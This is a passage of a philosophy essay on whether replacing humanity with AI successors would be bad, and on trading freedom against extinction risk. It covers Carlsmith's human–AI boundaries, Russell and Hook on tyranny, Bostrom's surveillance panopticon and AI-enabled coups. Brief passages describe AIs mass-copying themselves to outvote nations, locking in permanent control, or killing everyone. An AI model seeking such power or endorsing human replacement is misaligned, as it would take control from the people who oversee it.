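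*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, questions how much unconscious successors would be worth. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they played the piano brilliantly. Most of us would probably also see little point in a world where AIs like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, kept making discoveries in every field but nobody was conscious of any of it. A perfectionist who values achievement whether or not anyone experiences it might still approve.

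This doubt may not be enough to stop a supporter of the total view from favoring replacement. In our example, successors would bring 18 times as much total welfare as humanity if they were conscious, and none if they were not. Even if she thought there was only a 10% chance that they were conscious, replacement would have the higher expected total. She would do much better to wait, because research might settle the question, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake if unconscious machines had fully replaced humanity.

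The commentary also describes a "benign" form of extinction, in which people become conscious AIs. If a person can survive that change, which philosophers dispute, *Homo sapiens* could go extinct without anyone dying or losing their future. Anyone who objected would then have to appeal to the value of the species or of living in a human body.

### Siding with our own kind

People may want humanity to continue simply because they are human. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined that benevolent and far-sighted aliens came to Earth and concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Williams thought that if some people agreed to help the aliens, others could reasonably ask those people which side they were on. He thought we care specially about humans from our own point of view, and that the universe has no point of view from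 which humans could matter more.

Someone can oppose replacement without claiming that humans are better than AIs. A woman may help her brother before a kinder stranger, and in the same way she may want her own descendants to inherit the Earth. She might welcome a long series of small changes that each generation approved of, even if her remote descendants were as different from her as she is from the apes. But she would object if someone offered to sterilise her family and replace it with cleverer and happier people. She values the line of descent, so her objection need not depend on valuing freedom or diversity.

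Shiller warns that our attachment to our species resembles favouritism towards our own sex or race. Many people are ashamed of those attachments but proud of their love for their families. Whether concern for humanity is more like favouritism or family love may depend on what someone uses it to justify. A father does nothing wrong by paying for his own daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but he would if he stole the money from the stranger. Similarly, a preference for humans could justify having children and keeping enough land for them to live on, but not cruelty towards AIs.

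People can also become attached to AIs. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating beings with partly human qualities could make our lives more meaningful, in part because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This would be a "collective afterlife" of the kind that interests Scheffler. If the last humans loved their artificial offspring as most people love their grandchildren, and expected to be remembered by them, that would satisfy Lenman's reason for wanting successors, but not Frick's, because Frick thinks humanity's value doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to it.

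### Boundaries between humans and AIs

Even people who side with humanity have to decide how to treat AIs that already exist. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should relate to one another. One essay starts from a standard example of AI risk, an AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would pose a similar problem, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness.

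He separates two fears about such an AI. It might kill people and take their property, or its values might direct the future instead of ours. To consider the second fear alone, he imagines a group of *humans* who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Most of us would think this was their own business, just as we would if a neighbour collected stamps or listened to noise music.

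Suppose these paperclip-lovers are also unusually clever and productive. Without cheating anyone, they come to own most of the world's wealth, and most of the future's resources will go towards paperclips. Everyone else still has a secure and generous share. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a massacre. The neighbours could compete with the paperclip-lovers, but not treat them as invaders.

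Carlsmith thinks AIs with different values should get similar treatment, at least if they have moral status. He doesn't claim to have worked out the details, but the table shows roughly what his view implies.

| | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| AIs | Use their own resources as they like, and compete peacefully for more | Kill, steal or seize power by force, or keep slaves or torture anyone, even on their own property |
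| Humans | Defend themselves against AIs that do these things, and compete peacefully too | Enslave or oppress AIs, or use force against them or deny them influence just because their values differ |

He adds that people should actively help AIs when doing so requires little sacrifice. He is also unusually open to respecting sophisticated AIs that might not be conscious, because he doubts that so much should depend morally on our present idea of consciousness.

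Carlsmith's boundaries rule out replacing people by force but allow voluntary replacement, which gives people a good answer to anyone who would impose Shiller's conclusion on them. Artificial beings might use a farmer's land more efficiently than she does, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it, just as being larger and happier doesn't entitle another family to her house. She may still choose to leave her land to an AI, and she may decide not to have children.

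They also limit what humans may do to stay in charge. If peaceful AIs already shared the world with us, people could not exclude them from politics merely to keep the future human. Humans could then become powerless without anyone breaking a rule. If each copy of an AI had a vote, an AI that could make a million copies of itself in an afternoon might soon outvote a country. Carlsmith admits that the details of sharing power with AIs are difficult. A fair system might have to limit copying or count votes in some other way.

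All of this rests on respect for the freedom of humans and AIs alike, so it can't explain why humans should continue to exist. Carlsmith also warns that respect for boundaries may not be enough for a good future, because love, joy and even consciousness could disappear while everyone obeyed the rules. Those who care about these things need enough power to preserve them, and in the replacement case the successors could preserve them.

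### Deciding the replacement case

The table applies the arguments against extinction to the replacement case. It assumes that the successors live at least as well as people would have, and that nobody misled the last humans or made them unhappy.

| What someone values | Does she object to replacement? |
|---|---|
| The lives and choices of people now alive | No, because nobody dies early or loses their say |
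| The total of future welfare | No, and she may prefer it |
| Science and art | No, unless humans must produce them |
| Responsibility in the world | No, if the AIs can take responsibility |
| Human successors who will remember her | Only if she can't accept AIs in their place |
| Humanity for its own sake | Yes |
| Freedom in any being | No |
| Diversity among any beings | No, if the AIs add at least as much as humanity's end removes |
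| *Human* freedom or *human* diversity | Yes |

The answer about responsibility would not satisfy Jonas, because of his loyalty to the "Idea of Man". But his argument from responsibility gives him no grounds to object to AIs that could look after one another and the remaining animals. Obligations to the past are also less clear than the table can show. A soldier who died for liberty might be glad that free AIs benefited, while one who died for his grandchildren might feel betrayed.

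Someone who values diversity or freedom wherever it occurs has no objection to replacement as such if the AI successors live free and varied lives. A person who values diversity may still regret the loss of one kind of life, and would prefer a world with the AIs and a few human communities to a world with the AIs alone. But between a world with only AIs and one with only humans, she should choose the more diverse, which in the replacement case may well be the AIs' world. A person who values freedom has even less to regret, since the last humans were free and their successors are too.

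Someone who objects to human extinction in this case for the sake of freedom must think that *human* freedom matters in a way that the AIs' freedom can't make up for. Since the AIs decide how to live and answer to no master, the relevant difference must be that they aren't human. The same is true of diversity if the AIs have more cultures than we do. So the arguments from human freedom and human diversity here depend on valuing humanity. A defender of human freedom may think that humanity matters only while it is free, but she still has to think that being human matters.

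Frick and Cohen can object to human extinction without mentioning freedom or diversity, though their reasons may not be decisive. Cohen's town might give up its medieval church for a hospital, and billions of excellent lives could be worth at least as much as a hospital. But the town would not need to demolish the church if the hospital fit on the other 99% of the land.

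## When preventing extinction costs freedom or diversity

Keeping a few human communities alive alongside AIs might require very little sacrifice, but other ways of preventing extinction could require a great deal. To ensure that nobody ever builds a lethal machine, a government might have to watch everyone all the time. If survival, freedom and diversity are separate values, people may have to decide how much of one to give up for another. Philosophers argued about this in the 1950s, when the danger came from nuclear weapons.

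### Russell on tyranny and extinction

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated nuclear policy in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Some anti-Communists said they would rather see humanity die out than see Communism win. Russell argued against this view in *Has Man a Future?* (1961).

1. As long as human beings exist, they may reform a tyranny or overthrow it.
2. After extinction, nothing can improve.
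3. So even a dreadful tyranny leaves open the possibility of a better future, which extinction would close off.

History supports the first premise, since people eventually reformed or overthrew past tyrannies. Russell let his opponents assume that life under Communism would be as bad as its worst enemies believed, because his argument didn't require it to be tolerable. He made the same argument to Communists who preferred extinction to a Western victory.

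He also didn't think human life had been happy on the whole. He imagined the last man pleading for his species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead, and having to admit that most people since the invention of agriculture had lived in hardship. The man could still point to knowledge, art and love, and to what people might yet achieve. Someone who values freedom can accept this reasoning too, because people who survive a tyranny may one day be free.

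Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, demanded liberty or death. Russell approved, because Henry's death might have helped others become free. But he thought a nuclear war would leave nobody alive, or a few bands of plunderers, or at best harsh governments that rationed every necessity. Such a war couldn't produce the liberty people claimed to be fighting for. Russell also asked what right the two sides had to kill millions of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel. That objection rests on people's freedom to decide for themselves as well as on the value of their lives.

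Russell's policies had changed over time. Perkins (1994) explains that after the Second World War he hoped the United States, then the only nuclear power, could use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept world government or international control of atomic energy. In a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, Russell says he had always aimed to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster. The Crimson adds that he never recommends surrender in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*. Preferring tyranny to extinction didn't commit him to choosing tyranny while better options remained.

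### Hook's reply

Hook (1962) argued in a magazine symposium, *The Cold War and the West*, that the Cold War was about people's freedom to choose their own way of life, to say no to tyranny and "to be different".

Some of Hook's opponents claimed that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody will survive. Hook replied that, by the same reasoning, passengers on a sinking ship could do whatever they liked to one another in the rush for the lifeboats once it seemed everyone would drown. He was surely right that cruelty to a dying person is still wrong, but Russell could agree with that and still think it wrong to risk everyone's death.

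Hook's next argument is harder to answer. He asked why anyone had expected people to die fighting Hitler if fear of a horrible death justifies giving in to a tyrant. Those who died might complain that others now found the same evils perfectly tolerable. Russell's comment on Patrick Henry suggests a reply. The people who died fighting Hitler helped to free those who survived, whereas a war that killed everyone would free nobody. This justifies treating the two cases differently, but only if the war would kill everyone or destroy all hope of freedom.

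Hook called it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would end all life, and he expected a firm policy to prevent one. He also denied that war and surrender were the only options, because the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He thought that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead". So he and Russell disagreed about what was likely to happen as well as about values.

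Hook rejected the claim that life under *any* conditions is better than non-existence. This doesn't imply that every life under Communism is worse than non-existence. Similarly, a man who wouldn't take just any job might still rather work in a particular shop than starve.

### Jaspers on life worth living

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers saw both human extinction and totalitarian rule as serious dangers. Andren describes a 1956 radio broadcast in which Jaspers cited the wars in Korea and Indochina as evidence that the atomic bomb had not ended war. In his 1958 book on the bomb, Jaspers wrote that only one other problem was equally grave, a totalitarian rule that used terror to destroy all freedom and dignity. He thought the bomb threatened existence and totalitarian rule threatened "existence worth living", though he did not count every dictatorship as totalitarian.

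Jaspers returned to the comparison in television lectures in the 1960s. He said that free people might ruin themselves completely, but that without freedom ruin was certain. A year or so later he wrote that anyone who wants absolute security wants unfreedom and political death.

In this argument, "ruin" means both the extinction that free people risk and the loss, for people without freedom, of what makes their lives worth living. Someone who thinks a slave's life can still contain love and laughter will deny that the second kind of ruin is as complete as the first. Even someone who agrees with Jaspers can ask how long the loss of freedom would last. Jaspers's own life illustrates Russell's point that tyranny can end. He and his wife came within weeks of deportation but survived Nazi rule, and he later wrote freely about politics.

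Jaspers found neither danger acceptable, so he called for a radical change of heart. *Nuclear existentialism*, a critical survey of philosophers who wrote about the bomb, finds that they made fear of it a condition for finally achieving human freedom. If fear did lead to freedom, nobody would have to choose between freedom and survival, but hoping for this doesn't settle whether extinction or the loss of freedom would be worse.

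### Would an AI tyranny end?

Nazi rule ended because countries that were free, or at least hostile to Hitler, won a war against him. Hook noticed that a tyranny covering the whole world would have no such enemies. He imagined a government that alone possessed nuclear weapons ordering a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Anyone who had surrendered to save lives would have the same reason to obey that order.

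The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) develops this worry in his essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argues that past totalitarian governments were weakened by the deaths of their leaders, whose successors were often less committed, and by the existence of freer and richer countries abroad. Technology might remove the first weakness by letting rulers live much longer or making it easier to ensure loyal successors. World government would remove the second. Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

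He makes clear that his estimate is only a guess, and it predates the AI systems that now make long-lasting control easier to imagine. Value lock-in by AI systems wouldn't require any ruler to live for a thousand years.

Russell's first premise may be true of such a regime even if improvement is very unlikely. Suppose a tyranny has a 10% chance of falling in each century, so that its chance of lasting 50 centuries is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI reduced its chance of falling to 0.01% per century, it would have a 99.5% chance of lasting that long. Improvement would still be possible, but few people would want to rely on it. And if nobody could ever displace the rulers, as in the custody case, Russell's argument would give no reason to prefer tyranny to extinction. He would have to appeal instead to the knowledge, art and love that people might still enjoy under tyranny.

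### Surveillance to keep people alive

Even people who value freedom might accept some loss of it if one person could kill everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

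Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. His definition of devastation also includes outcomes far short of extinction, such as the deaths of 15% of the world's population.

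Ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose one person in 100 million would use an easily made weapon to kill everyone. That is 80 people in a population of eight billion. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each of them, they would have only about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of stopping them all.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might do better. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI would analyse the recordings as they came in. If it detected something suspicious, a human officer would look at the recording and decide what to do. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic government entrench itself. It might therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of permanent tyranny.

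He also considers making people's motives less varied, so that fewer people would want to destroy anything. If this removed only the desire to commit mass murder, hardly anyone who values diversity would object. But a government that didn't know who was dangerous might discourage every unusual religion or way of life as a precaution. People could then lose much of their cultural variety to prevent 80 people from acting, and most of those who had to change would never have hurt anyone.

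### Would limits on AI concentrate power?

The same worry arises for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licensing requirements or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that these limits would be very hard to enforce, since the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and would leave fewer companies supplying AI. If many services depended on one model, a single flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

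Yudkowsky and Soares defend much stricter limits in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want countries to gather the most powerful AI chips in places where inspectors from several countries can check that nobody uses them to develop more capable AI. They suggest that even nine of the best chips of 2024 would be too many to keep unmonitored in a garage. This would give governments a new power over computing. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that whoever won a race to superintelligence would gain no power, because the AI would kill the winner along with everyone else.

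The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, like electricity, and to remain under human control. If they are right, strict limits would concentrate power and prevent few deaths. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, having many competing developers would only create more ways for humanity to go extinct.

Unlimited AI development could also lead to tyranny. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could help a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. A fair comparison therefore has to include the risk of tyranny both with and without limits on AI development. The risk with limits depends on who enforces them. Inspectors from rival countries would find it harder to conspire than a single agency under one president.

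### How much is unfree survival worth?

People who agree about all these risks might still disagree about what to do. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a policy cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but raises the risk of permanent survival without freedom from 2% to 10%. Let free survival be worth 1, extinction 0, and permanent survival without freedom *v*.

| | Extinction | Permanent unfreedom | Free survival | Expected value |
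|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.88 + 0.02*v* |
| With the policy | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.85 + 0.10*v* |

The policy is worthwhile only if 0.85 + 0.10*v* is greater than 0.88 + 0.02*v*, which means that *v* must exceed 0.375.

Suppose Ana cares only about whether humanity exists. For her, unfree survival is as good as free survival, so *v* is 1. The policy raises the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95, so she should support it. Ben reads Hook as saying that permanent tyranny is no better than extinction, so he sets *v* at 0. For him, the policy lowers the expected value from 0.88 to 0.85. If he instead thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as free survival is good, *v* is −1, and the policy lowers the expected value from 0.86 to 0.75.

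An argument about survival alone can't settle who is right. It may show that free survival is better than extinction, but that establishes only that 1 is greater than 0. Ana gets *v* = 1 by adding that nothing except survival matters. Someone who adds up welfare has to ask how many people would live under the tyranny and how happy they would be. Because of the dystopia problem, she might even set *v* above 1 if the unfree population were large and comfortable enough. Anyone who values freedom has to decide how much weight to give it.

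We can add Russell's argument to the calculation. If a tyranny that looks permanent has a probability *q* of giving way to freedom, and we ignore the time lost before then, Ben should value the outcome at *q* instead of 0, even if he thinks life under tyranny is worth nothing. He should support the policy if *q* is above 37.5%. If AI made recovery almost impossible, *q* would be close to zero and he should oppose it.

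The same calculation could apply to diversity if we replace unfree survival with survival that is free but culturally uniform. On MacAskill's version of the saturation view, eight billion happy people with one culture are almost as valuable as eight billion with many, so *v* would be close to 1. Someone who gave cultural variety much more weight might set *v* below 0.375 and reject the policy.

The threshold also depends on how well people design the policy. If it lowers the risk of extinction by *e* and raises the risk of permanent unfreedom by *u*, it is worthwhile only if

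*v* > 1 − *e*/*u*.

Here *e* is five percentage points and *u* is eight. If independent courts and regular elections cut *u* to five points, the policy would be worthwhile for any *v* above 0. If they cut it to two and a half points, the policy would be worthwhile for any *v* above −1, so even someone who thought permanent tyranny somewhat worse than extinction could support it. People who disagree about *v* can therefore still agree to look for policies with a smaller *u*.

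### Objections from rights

The calculation gives the same value to every world in which people remain free, so it leaves out small losses of freedom. If these are very likely, they can matter as much as a great loss that is unlikely. For example, if everyone had to wear a camera, life would be less free even if no tyrant ever took over. Suppose this reduced the value of free survival from 1 to 0.95. With the policy, the expected value would be 0.8075 + 0.10*v*, and *v* would have to exceed about 0.91 instead of 0.375.

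Some people will think this correction misses the point. Suppose locking up an innocent biologist for life would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, this would save 8,000 lives on average. Many of us would still think it wrong to lock her up, because she has a right to her freedom that others may not take away for the sake of a better total. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called such rights *side constraints*. They limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals, including the goal of protecting rights. A government that respected them would not justify its surveillance on the grounds that it prevented more violations than it committed.

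Such rights seem unlikely to be absolute. If locking up the biologist for a week were certain to prevent everyone's death, most people would probably do it. Nozick himself left open whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Someone who makes an exception to prevent certain disaster needn't make one for every small reduction in risk, though she will have trouble saying exactly when the exception applies.

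Rights can also support limits on freedom. Russell complained that neutral countries had never agreed to die in somebody else's war. Similarly, most people haven't agreed to a 10% risk of dying because of somebody else's AI. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose that risk could support inspections of data centres, which mainly burden companies that choose to do something dangerous, and still refuse to wear a camera around their neck. They wouldn't need to choose a value for *v* to take either position.
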